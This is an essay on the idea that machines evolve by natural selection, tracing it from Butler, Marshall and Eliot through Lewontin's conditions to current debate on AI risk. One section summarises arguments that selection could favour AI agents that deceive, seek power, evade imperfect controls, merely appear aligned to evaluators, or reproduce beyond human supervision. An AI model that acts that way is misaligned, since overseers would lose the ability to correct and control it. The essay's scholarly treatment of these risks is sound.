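# The idea that machines undergo Darwinian evolution, from Samuel Butler to the debate on AI risk

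## What would have to be true for machines to evolve

The idea that machines evolve as animals and plants do is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Four years after *On the Origin of Species* (1859), the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in his article *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Many people have taken up the idea since. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, and in the 1950s programmers ran simple self-copying programs. In the 2020s several researchers have warned that natural selection could turn artificial intelligence (AI) against the people who make it.

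These writers used "evolve" in different senses. Some meant only that each generation of engines improves on the last, while others meant that machines would breed. Biology has a test for evolution by natural selection that does not assume living organisms, so it can be used to judge their claims.

### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. The usual test for it comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin's shorthand for the third principle is "fitness is heritable".

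The shorthand turned out to be awkward because the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not, as the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones this year, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height doesn't affect reproduction the year after. Lewontin later required only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The working test therefore requires variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction that depend on the inherited traits.

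The process stops if any of these is missing. Selection can't act on a population of identical machines. If the machines differ but every kind leaves equally many copies, the mix changes only by accident. Accidents can still change a population a good deal. If a storm happens to sink most of the blue boats in a harbour, the fleet becomes redder, and the yard may go on painting new boats red, even though the colour didn't help any boat stay afloat. Biologists call this kind of change drift, and it has no tendency to produce anything useful.

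The list does not include genes, scarcity or random variation, though people associate all three with evolution. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and thought cultural transmission would do. To illustrate selection without scarcity, he gave the case of two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use, where the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the population. Godfrey-Smith allows for variation that is biased toward useful changes, which matters for machines because engineers rarely alter a design blindly.

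Lewontin did not even require life. One of his examples was a set of test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Miscopied molecules turned up, and some of them spread. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With that chemical in the tube the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. Without it both doubled every minute, and the mutant had no advantage at all. So "fitter" means fitter in some particular environment, and a claim that one kind of machine will outcompete another ought to say where. (Whether selection really works in any material is a larger thesis with its own history.)

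### A fleet of boats

In a hypothetical harbour of 100 boats, 10 are of a better design and 90 are of a plain one. Each season the yard builds three copies of every better boat and two of every plain boat, then breaks up the originals. After one season there are 30 better boats and 180 plain ones, so the better design's share of the fleet has risen from 10% to 14.3%.

The general rule is the simplest mathematical model of natural selection, known as the replicator dynamics, which Godfrey-Smith sets out in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. If p is the share of the better design in one season, its share in the next is

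p′ = 3p / (3p + 2(1 − p)).

After ten seasons of this there are 590,490 better boats and 92,160 plain ones, so the better design makes up 86.5% of the total. Plain boats have become a minority even though their number has grown about a thousandfold and no individual boat has changed.

Now suppose the yard cannot copy a design reliably. Whichever boat it copies, one new boat in ten has the better design and nine are plain. The better boats still get three copies each. In the first season the yard builds 210 boats, as before, but only 21 of them, or 10%, have the better design, and the share stays at 10% every season after that. The boats vary and some are copied more than others, but without inheritance the better design does not become more common.

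Real copying lies somewhere between these extremes. The table adds a yard where the better design has a copying fidelity (the probability that a copy matches its original) of 90%. One in ten copies of a better boat comes out plain, while copies of plain boats are always plain.

| Season | Exact copies | 90% fidelity | Copies unrelated to originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 12.9% | 10% |
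| 2 | 20.0% | 16.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 29.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 53.9% | 10% |
| Long run | 100% | 70% | 10% |

At 70% fidelity, the ten better boats yield 30 copies, of which 21 are true, and the better design's share stays at exactly 10%. It stays there even though boats vary, copies tend to resemble their originals, and the better design leaves more copies. The geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates the two effects at work. One term measures how differences in reproduction change the population, here a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and the other measures the effect of faulty inheritance, here a loss of 4.3 points. Godfrey-Smith uses cases of this sort, some of them adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, to show that Lewontin's conditions are a good approximation but don't guarantee evolution. Anyone who claims that machines evolve therefore needs to explain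 how accurately they are copied.

So far the yard has only changed the mix of two existing designs. For anything complicated to evolve, new variants must keep appearing, and selection helps with this indirectly. Suppose a careless carpenter occasionally makes a better rudder by luck. While only ten boats have the good hull, the better rudder will almost always end up on a plain boat, but once most of the fleet has that hull, the rudder will probably end up on a boat that has it too. Improvements accumulate this way, provided copying is accurate enough to preserve the earlier ones.

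### Learning, repair and inheritance

The harbour's fleet evolved although none of its boats changed. A boat can also improve without any evolution. If an owner refits the same boat every winter, it may become superb, but there is no population and no descent. The same goes for a chess program that improves with practice. Many predictions about "evolving" machines describe a single machine getting better, which may be important but is not natural selection. Scrapping bad machines is not enough either. If a navy retires its leaky ships and builds none, the average ship improves, but the improvement stops once the last leaky ship has gone.

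The two kinds of change combine when an individual passes on what it acquired during its life. Animals pass on little or none of this through their genes. A dog that has learned to fetch does not have puppies that are born knowing how. Machines do not have this limit, so the yard can use the refitted boat as the pattern for new ones. Most current AI is built on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. These are set during training, so copying them also copies the results of the training.

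Lewontin's conditions allow acquired traits to be inherited, since they require only that offspring resemble their parents. This could make evolution much faster. *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, defines "evolvable AI" as AI systems whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. But the more of the improvement that comes from learning or deliberate design, the less selection explains.

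### Nature and the breeder

The arithmetic of the fleet is the same whatever makes the yard copy one design more often. Plain boats may tend to sink before anyone can copy them, which would be natural selection in the everyday sense. Or the owner may order more of the boats he likes. This would be artificial selection, or breeding, in which a person uses his own criterion to choose which variants to copy.

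Lewontin's conditions hold for both natural and artificial selection, and Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical divide between them in biology. Brandon goes further and calls artificial selection just one type of natural selection, in a remark that *The causes of COVID-19* quotes. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, by the historians Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), describes how Darwin saw a gradation, with "unconscious" selection between planned breeding and selection in nature. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value, other traits are inherited along with the valued ones, and over generations the breed changes in ways that nobody intended.

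But the distinction strongly affects what kind of creature evolves. The philosopher Boudry (2025) uses dogs as an example in his essay *The Selfish Machine*. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they pass Lewontin's test. Yet people are likely to put down a dog that attacks someone, or keep it from mating, and most dogs are friendly. For Boudry, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control.

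### Three meanings of "machines evolve"

In the weakest sense, machines evolve if their designs descend from earlier designs. Shipbuilders copy an existing ship with alterations, keep the alterations that work and drop the rest, and after a century there is a family tree of ships. People do the copying and choosing, since the ships cannot reproduce. Boudry sees OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as a lineage of this type. Rival firms borrow from each other, so such lineages tend to mix, which weakens the analogy with species. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine*, the academic paper behind the essay, that selection has less effect as lineages mix.

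In assisted reproduction, an individual machine has offspring, but humans must carry out at least one of the necessary steps. The harbour is an example if the yard uses each boat as the pattern for the next. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) imagines another case, in which parents pass the algorithms on their own AI devices to the devices they give their children. The child's device inherits from one particular machine with its own history, not from a manufacturer's drawing. The people doing the copying need not intend any evolutionary result.

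In the strongest sense, autonomous reproduction means that machines copy machines without needing human work. They would still depend on their surroundings. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the subject, point out that nothing is truly self-reproducing, because copying always takes a suitable environment as well as a suitable structure, just as a rabbit needs grass. A computer worm can spread between machines without human help, but it needs hardware that people built and keep supplied with electricity, so whether its reproduction counts as autonomous depends on how much of that support one includes. Autonomous copying also doesn't guarantee evolution. Taylor and Dorin distinguish machines that copy themselves faithfully from machines whose copies vary in heritable ways, and only the second kind can evolve.

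Machines could reproduce without controlling their own reproduction, as dogs do when breeders decide which ones mate. *Robot Evolution*, a discussion of the ethics of evolving robots, proposes a similar arrangement in which automated equipment would build the offspring, but only in a central facility where people could test each robot, limit the numbers and shut everything down.

### Which fears need autonomous reproduction

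The prediction that machines will keep improving at whatever people pay for assumes only that new designs descend from earlier ones. So does the worry that people will become unable to do without machines. Two other claims need more care. One is that machines will become selfish, meaning that they will have traits that promote their own survival and copying at others' expense. The other is that people will lose control of them.

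Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and concluded that selfish traits are likely. He argued that competition would push companies and armies to adopt the most effective agents, which would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, even if machines did not breed by themselves. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the conditions but reject the inference, because the conditions are so easy to meet. Hendrycks's own table of things that meet them includes legal systems. They argue that blind selection among things that reproduce on their own tends to produce selfishness, whereas customers and developers mostly want AI that is safe and does as it is told.

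Müller and his co-authors call selection under human control the "breeder" scenario and selection by an open environment the "ecosystem" scenario. They think that breeding is dangerous too. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and that testing behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Any imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical treatment, similarly concludes that strong enough human control can make it advantageous for an AI to be aligned, that is, to act as people want, but that a system may instead merely appear aligned to its evaluators.

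This seems right but incomplete. It implies that selfish traits can get in without autonomous reproduction if the breeder's tests don't fully match what the breeder wants. How far those traits would spread depends on how often the tests catch them, and dog breeding suggests that a breeder with a clear criterion and many generations can limit them fairly well.

Whether a loss of control lasts depends partly on whether machines can reproduce without human work. As long as each new copy needs that work, people can end a lineage by refusing to do it. They might not refuse, because the machines have deceived them or because no firm or country will stop before its rivals do. Autonomous reproduction would remove the option altogether, and the two camps largely agree on this point. Boudry and Friederich grant that superintelligent machines reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger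 human societies. They disagree with Müller and colleagues about how near that is, and about whether a deceptive system could get from human-controlled breeding to the open environment on its own.

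## Samuel Butler and the Victorian origin of the argument

In July 1860, less than a year after Darwin's book appeared, his friend the American botanist Asa Gray reviewed it for the *Atlantic Monthly*. The review, *Darwin on the Origin of Species*, illustrates natural selection by comparing the history of species with the history of shipping. Fitting an old boat with a new rig or rudder corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender", the changes would pass to their offspring, as they do in cattle. Old boats wear out or sink, and people choose the best sorts for each use. In time, one primordial boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between go out of use.

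Gray called this natural selection, but it is closer to breeding, since people do most of the selecting, though shipwrecks also eliminate some ships. Gray also made inheritance conditional, with an "if". When a London publisher reissued the review in 1861, he strengthened that sentence by adding that "like begets like" is the great rule in nature. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas in the nineteenth century, suggests that this may be the first published analogy between biological evolution and technology, but cautions that Gray was not necessarily thinking of machines that reproduce. His aim was theological, to show that Darwin's theory left room for God to create species separately. He compared such a species to a steamship, which builders sensibly make on a new plan.

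### The letter to the *Press*

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a clergyman's son who refused to follow his father into the Church and went to New Zealand to farm sheep, some 90 miles from Christchurch. He read Darwin soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch *Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler treated the descent of machines as a fact. He asked what kind of creature would succeed humans as the dominant one on earth, and answered that people were building it themselves.

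Butler's first premise is that machines descend from earlier machines. He claims that all of them come from the lever, including the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. He says the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. His best evidence is the tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad, flat foot under the bowl so that a hot pipe could rest on a table without marking it. By the 1860s the foot had shrunk to a small knob with no function. Butler compares it to the rudimentary organs of animals, which are useless to the animals but show what their ancestors were like.

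The pipe is good evidence of inheritance. Nobody designing a pipe from scratch would include a useless knob, so the makers must have been copying older pipes. The claim of a single ancestor is less convincing, since the *Great Eastern* combined a hull with steam engines that did not descend from boats. Pipe makers pass on the design, but the pipes themselves have no offspring, so this premise establishes only a lineage of designs, which is the weakest sense in which machines evolve.

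Machines also improve much faster than animals and plants, and Butler expects them to keep doing so until they overtake us. Speed isn't one of Lewontin's conditions, and here it suggests that people are selecting the machines, as breeders select animals. In a footnote, Butler explains that useless organs are rarer in machines because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection, though less surely. If people's choices explain the pace, it will last only as long as people keep choosing improvements.

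The third premise is that people are giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will do for them what intellect did for humanity. Butler offers no example, but the governor of a steam engine, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast, would fit. A governor improves a single machine, and it affects selection only if factories order more of the machines that need less watching. Victorian owners had a good reason to do so, because it saved wages.

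Butler then turns to reproduction. He writes that people feed machines, repair them and make new ones from their remains, and that machinery already helps to make machinery, "often after its own kind". The same sight had impressed the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli in Manchester's factories two decades earlier. Butler first says that the delivery of young machines will "remain always in our hands", but he contradicts this a few lines later by suggesting that machines may develop reproductive organs, since he thinks nothing would please people more than a fertile union between two steam engines.

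Butler is clearer about who does the selecting. He says that "subservience to the use of man" has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People alter machines, copy the altered designs, and build more of those that serve them well. So all three of Lewontin's conditions hold, and the selection is artificial. In 1910 an editorial in *Century Path*, an American Theosophist newsletter that *Babbage Meets Darwin* cites, objected to comparisons of this kind because technology needs conscious human selection. But dog breeding needs it too, and dogs still evolve, so the objection doesn't show that machines don't. Human selection is a problem for Butler's conclusion, though, because breeding machines for usefulness should produce useful machines. He needs some other reason to think that they will end up as our masters.

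Butler argues that machines will gain supremacy because people are coming to depend on them. Every day, he says, more people tend machines and more devote their lives to improving them. The machines don't have to rebel or even want anything, because people will have arranged their lives around what machines need. This is the most plausible part of the argument, but "supremacy" is a strong word for this dependence. Farmers have arranged their lives around wheat for thousands of years without being ruled by it.

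### Kind masters and a call to arms

Butler thought that man would become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to man, and that this would probably be an improvement on our "present wild state". The machines would feel no jealousy or avarice, and they would look after us because they needed us, much as we look after cattle. He added that our use of meat has increased the happiness of the lower animals far more than it has reduced it, a claim that is hard to take as sincere.

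Even taken seriously, the reassurance is weak. A farmer who depends on his herd has a reason to keep it going, but he can do that while treating individual animals badly. The reassurance also holds only while the machines need people, above all to help them reproduce. If the machines developed the reproductive organs that Butler imagines, they would lose much of their reason to be kind.

After predicting a comfortable captivity for humans, Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against machines. He wants people to destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If that is impossible, he says, it proves that our servitude has already begun. This argument counts any refusal as evidence of servitude, although people might keep their machines simply because they are worth having. Butler soon took a different view in "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), where he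 treated machines as extra human limbs, and he restated the case against them in "The Book of the Machines", part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

### Marshall's machine

Alfred Marshall (1842–1924), later one of the founders of modern economics, gave the first clear statement of natural selection among machines. In about 1867, when he was a young fellow of a Cambridge college with a passion for the philosophy of mind, he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a discussion society there. He wanted to see how much of mental life a mechanism could reproduce.

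Marshall imagined a machine with sensors, moving parts and many wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine links them with a loose band, and each repetition tightens the band. Eventually the band is tight enough that turning one wheel turns the other. The machine has then learned an association, as a dog learns to connect the sound of a dish with food. Marshall also described how the machine could learn from the good and bad results of its actions.

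He then supposed that the machine "might make others like itself". *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes him as saying that the descendants "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances". Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and have the best chance of staying active long, and natural selection would be "in full operation".

Marshall's machines vary by accident, their offspring resemble them, and the environment selects among them. Nobody feeds the machines or decides which of them to copy, so they reproduce autonomously. Marshall gives the better machines a longer working life, but he doesn't say that they leave more descendants, which selection requires. He presumably assumed that a machine that runs longer makes more copies, which is reasonable as long as it keeps making them. His phrase "hereditary and accumulated instinct" also suggests that descendants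 might start with some of the associations their parents had learned. If so, the machines would inherit acquired traits as well as accidental ones.

Marshall was more hopeful than Butler about where this would lead. He thought natural selection might help his machines cooperate, communicate ideas, and even develop sympathy and a moral character. He did not explain how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall still thought it absurd for an inventor to expect a machine to evolve inventions more complex than itself. The question remained unresolved until von Neumann took it up.

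The paper had almost no influence on the later debate. Marshall's audience was small, though it included distinguished members such as the logician John Venn, and the paper was not published until 1994. The tradition therefore grew out of Butler's version, in which people select the machines.

### Eliot's unconscious successors

The novelist George Eliot (Mary Ann Evans) took up the subject in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). In it, the narrator argues with a friend, Trost, who looks forward to machines doing all the unpleasant work. The narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins one by one and reject the light ones, and fears that the human race will invent machines that put labourers, and eventually the educated, out of work.

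Trost objects that machines need people to build, feed and supervise them, so "when we cease, they cease". The narrator replies that machines need less supervision as they improve, and that they might eventually acquire "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", whether by human design or as an unforeseen result. After that, she says, natural selection must drive humans out.

In this story, people lose their work first, and their bodies and minds decay from disuse while they still own the machines. By the time machines can reproduce, most of humanity is already too feeble to compete. Eliot's narrator applies natural selection to competition between machines and people, whereas Marshall applied it to competition among machines. The narrator doesn't say whether the machines vary, how accurately they copy themselves, or what they and people would compete for. One kind of thing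 could displace another without any of this, as rats can wipe out an island's birds before evolving at all.

Her most original idea is that the successors would do everything people do, including using language, without feeling or being aware of anything. The narrator calls consciousness an "idle parasite" that machines would do better without, and imagines the planet full of silent speeches and music, with nobody there to enjoy even the silence. But Eliot frames the prophecy comically, and her narrator finally admits that nobody really holds these views.

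Butler complained that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* says Eliot quite likely alluded to the novel but could have reached the same ideas independently. She had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication, she knew Darwin, and her partner George Henry Lewes was writing about whether animals are machines.

### Was Butler joking?

Most of the evidence that Butler was joking comes from his own statements. In May 1872 he wrote to Darwin that he had worked out the "obviously absurd theory" that machines were about to supplant the human race. He had first developed it for fun. He said he used it in *Erewhon* to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible, and that his target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by the theologian Joseph Butler. In the preface to the second edition he denied that he had meant to laugh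 at Darwin.

Many critics have not believed him. Hans-Peter Breuer and Daniel Howard, who edited *Erewhon* in 1981, thought Butler at least seemed to show, by applying evolution to machines, that Darwin's theory was more metaphor than explanation. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, grants that the machine pieces can be read as incidental satire of the theory but sees them mainly as thought experiments. Darwin had argued that the line between species and varieties is a matter of convenience. On this reading, Butler was applying the same argument to the line between living and lifeless things to see where it would lead.

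Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, goes further and reads the machine chapters as serious philosophy. He notes that in 1887 Butler described all his other writing on biology as a development of them. Allen remarks of the disclaimers that a writer who expects readers to miss his intention should not be writing satire.

Butler admired Darwin and wanted his good opinion, so his letter to him is not neutral evidence. But Butler still recalled the machine idea as a source of amusement in 1880, after the two had fallen out. He added that the 1863 letter was "certainly not good" and that he had believed more in its sequel, which treated machines as limbs. So Kerrigan's reading, that Butler was playing with an idea that interested him, seems the best one for 1863. He probably didn't expect steam engines to take over, though this doesn't settle whether the argument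 works.

### Luck or cunning

Butler's later attack on Darwin, which he made in several books ending with *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887), makes "Darwin among the machines" an odd label for his view. As Allen explains, Butler accepted that the better adapted survive, but he denied that natural selection could build anything if variations arose by chance. He held that without some steady direction, any amount of selection would end in stagnation. In his view, the direction came from the creatures themselves, which respond to their needs and pass on what they have acquired through a kind of unconscious memory. This was a version of the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

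The 1863 letter already explains the shrunken foot of the pipe by "use and disuse", and it gives natural selection no part in the evolution of machines. Butler later admitted that when he first read Darwin he had taken "natural selection" and "descent with modification" to mean much the same thing. Kerrigan dates Butler's full understanding of the difference to the last stages of work on *Life and Habit*, which came out at the end of 1877. Butler therefore predicted the evolution of machines before he had separated the fact of descent from Darwin's explanation of it, so Marshall has the better claim to have founded machine Darwinism.

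Butler's change of mind does not undo his earlier argument, though it leaves less for selection to explain. His theory also suits machines better than animals. The German biologist August Weismann objected that an animal's reproductive cells are set apart early in its development, so it cannot pass on changes to the rest of its body. Butler answered that even a very small effect would be enough if it accumulated over generations, but later research in biology has mostly contradicted him. Machines have no such barrier, since an engineer who sees a boiler burst can make the next one thicker.

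## Are machines human limbs, or are humans the machines' reproductive organs?

Two years after his letter on machines, Butler sent the *Press* a second article that contradicted it. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work") appeared on 29 July 1865, when he was back in England, and was collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler writes that it is a mistake to treat machines as creatures in their own right and to expect them to triumph over us, as "a previous correspondent" had done. He doesn't mention that he was the correspondent.

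In the new article, Butler describes a tool as a detachable limb. His story starts with an ape that picked up a stick. Millions of years of carrying sticks made its descendants walk upright, and they also used the sticks as clubs and levers. Humans became a "vertebrate machinate mammal", an animal that deliberately adds to its own body. For him, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. Bees have no hands and add no limbs, so their way of life has hardly changed for centuries.

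On this view, selection acts on people together with their tools. Butler writes that our ancestors' new limbs were "preserved by natural selection and incorporated into human society", but he doesn't explain how. Perhaps groups with good ploughs fed more children than groups without them. Inheritance is harder to trace, because a child can learn about the plough from a neighbour. Butler says people are the offspring of the technology around them as well as of their parents. So the argument works best for competition between whole societies.

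Butler also applies the idea that machines are limbs to individuals. He claims that the main varieties of humankind are now the rich and the poor, and proposes to rate a man by the horsepower he can pay for, which makes the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms yet seen. A rich man can leave his carriage to his son, so here the son, taken together with his tools, does resemble his parent. But selection would also require the rich to have more surviving children than the poor, and Butler doesn't claim that they do. He admits he would not like to be held to this part of the article.

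### The bee and the clover

Butler returned to the opposite view in *Erewhon*, whose narrator visits a country where a treatise, "The Book of the Machines," persuaded people to destroy their machines long ago. The treatise's middle chapter, *The Machines*, answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. It argues that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of clover's system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way.

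A second objection is that machines don't make their own kind. Thimbles, for example, are made by machinery and not by other thimbles. The author answers that a complicated machine is "a city or society" rather than a single thing. Each part of a steam engine has its own specialised breeders, machines that make only that part, and others put the parts together. Most ants and bees never breed, and he suggests that perhaps only certain classes of machine will breed.

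This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reproduction needs two parents of the same kind, but it explains less about inheritance. A bee carries pollen between flowers without altering it, and the seed gets its traits from the two clover plants. The lathe that cuts a piston carries nothing over from the previous piston. The traits pass through drawings, patterns and the knowledge of engineers, who change them along the way. People therefore do much more for the steam engine than the bee does for clover, since they also store its hereditary information and supply most of its variation.

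The treatise explains better than the 1863 letter why people keep breeding machines. It concedes that a machine goes extinct when it stops being useful, but argues that machines, which cannot fight each other, "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who fails to encourage the good machines and scrap the bad is "left behind in the race of competition", so people go on making machines "breed always better and better". For example, a mill owner who refuses the new loom loses his customers to one who buys it, even if both would have preferred to keep the old looms.

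Nor can everybody simply stop using machines. The author reckons that people stripped of all machines, and of the knowledge to make more, would be extinct in six weeks. Steam has also allowed the population to grow, so giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the population without any more food. This is how "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". But the pressure on each owner comes from other people rather than from the machines, so the mill owners could keep the old looms if they all agreed to do so and held each other to it.

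In the last of the machine chapters, Butler then has another Erewhonian argue that machines are human limbs. When a man digs, this writer says, the spade's shaft is an extra bone in his forearm and the iron plate is a new kind of hand. His one serious worry is that machines will make people's powers so equal that the weak survive and pass on their weakness, until the body is a useless remnant. Eliot's narrator later feared a similar decay, but from disuse. The limb writer loses the debate. After years of argument over a mangle popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and civil wars follow.

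### Kapp's organs and McLuhan's bees

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp turned the limb view into a general theory in *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877), which Kirkwood and Weatherby (2018), in *Operations of Culture*, call arguably the first philosophy of technology. His central idea, "organ projection", is that people model their tools on their own bodies, mostly without realising it, and come to understand themselves through what they have made. In his account, the axe is modelled on the arm, the lens on the eye, and the telegraph network on the nerves.

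Kapp claimed that every artefact he had examined copied some part of the body. He also said, in a chapter on the state in the German original, *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik*, that he had no right to speak of a railway or telegraph "organism". For him the organism was always the human one. But his theory is about where tools get their shapes, which doesn't settle whom they serve, since a tool can copy one creature's body and serve another, as a hunter's duck decoy does.

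The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan used both images about a page apart in *Understanding Media*. McLuhan (1964) first describes any technology as an "extension or self-amputation of our physical bodies", then says that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world", as the bee is of the plant world, and that the machines provide him with wealth in return. Brey (2000), in *Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, discusses McLuhan together with Kapp as a theorist of extension, but the sex-organ image is much closer to Butler's bee and clover.

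McLuhan saw no conflict between the two pictures, because he thought that anyone who uses an extension must also serve it, as a cowboy serves his horse and an executive his clock. The pictures are compatible as long as the tool is good for its user. A spade lengthens the digger's arm, so people make more spades. The two pictures lead to different predictions only when the change that would help people differs from the change that would get more machines made.

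### Whose reproduction does a tool serve?

Biologists can handle such cases with the idea of the extended phenotype, which Richard Dawkins set out in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, and Dawkins argued that it can include things outside the body. If beavers with genes for building better dams leave more offspring, the dam is as much a beaver trait as the teeth. Butler came close to this idea in the opening chapter of the treatise in *Erewhon*, where he wrote that a hen makes her eggshell inside her body and her nest outside it, but that the nest is no more of a machine than the shell.

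The same reasoning applies when one organism's genes affect another organism's body. One parasitic fluke must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. It makes infected ants climb blades of grass, where sheep are likely to eat them. The climbing evolved because it spreads the fluke's genes. A trait therefore serves the organism whose reproduction it evolved to promote, even when it appears in another organism's body.

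Human tools don't fit the theory as neatly as dams do, since two spades usually differ because of their makers' decisions, not anybody's genes. But we can still ask the question by comparing lineages of people with lineages of designs, if a design's "interest" means whatever causes people to make more copies of it. For any trait of a machine, we can look for a change that would help its users' families but reduce the number of copies, or the reverse. The machine is acting as a limb if the trait has followed the users' interest, while the users are acting as its reproductive organs if the trait has followed the number of copies. If no such change exists, we can't use the trait to answer the question.

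The length of a spade's handle is no evidence of whether the spade is our limb or we are its reproductive organs, because a comfortable spade is better for the digger and also sells better. Durability is better evidence because it helps the owner but reduces production. A spade that lasts forty years saves a family the price of several others, so the factory makes fewer. Good spades do last for decades, because gardeners notice when one breaks and buy a different make next time. In this respect the spade is a limb. But this depends on buyers being able to judge what they buy, so a trait that shows up only after years of use could instead evolve to increase production at the user's expense.

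Cigarettes spread even though they harm the people who use them. Cigarettes without nicotine would be easier to give up, and smokers would live longer if they did, but factories would then make far fewer cigarettes. Ordinary cigarettes have kept their nicotine, against their users' interest. Much of the harm comes after smokers have had their children, so smoking shortens lives more than it reduces the number of descendants, but smoking during pregnancy also harms babies.

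The manufacturer also gains from every copy of the cigarette, so it doesn't follow that the cigarette has won. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human*, asks whether we should think of technology as a strategy of humans towards nature or of some humans over others. The cigarette looks like a strategy of some humans over others. If nicotine began to lose the companies money, they would presumably take it out. The cigarette is therefore the company's limb. If we apply a test that covers only users and machines, we can mistake one person's tool for a parasite on everyone.

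The test goes wrong in a different way with the contraceptive pill, which spreads while reducing the number of children its users have. Taken literally, the test would class the pill as a parasite, although it does what its users want. Humans have aims besides leaving descendants, so the test should also take into account what the people involved want.

Butler's comparison of humans to bees is strongest for a product that multiplies even though its users and owners would all prefer fewer. Two rival navies might each build more battleships because the other does, and end up poorer and no safer. The number of battleships then grows without benefiting either side, much as Butler predicted in his argument about competition. But the two governments could agree to stop, as the main naval powers did for a time in 1922. Clover also depends on bees to reproduce, but bees have no way to agree to stop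 visiting it.

### One individual made of people and AI

Both pictures assume that humans and machines remain separate lineages. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises a 2025 proposal by Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day form a single "evolutionary individual", a unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole. The precedent is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. Humans could supply reproduction and energy, while AI handled the information.

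The early signs Rainey and Hochberg give are that AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, that people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and that doing without AI is getting harder. These show growing dependence, which Butler had already described in the case of steam, but not that people and AI reproduce together. Hochberg calls such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier ones produced more complex and stable forms, though this may not make up for the autonomy the parts lost.

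*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026, *Comptes Rendus Biologies*) considers how a lineage's own product could become its partner. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when the new component comes from within the lineage. Most such components, including duplicated genes and human language, change how a lineage evolves without creating a new individual. But some become parasites of the lineage that produced them. Certain cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as an animal's own cells and now pass from one animal to another, evolving in their own right.

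Rainey sees three routes for AI. In the first, AI systems last a long time and change the conditions in which people live, but don't reproduce. He puts today's language models roughly here, because developers update and retrain them, and calls this "persistence without descent". (Boudry, by contrast, counts successive models as a lineage.) In the second, AI systems reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as separate species do. In the third, children inherit AI from their parents, as in Rainey's earlier example of family devices. This route depends on a reliable rule that the child's system derives from the parents', but the AI need not be part of anybody's body.

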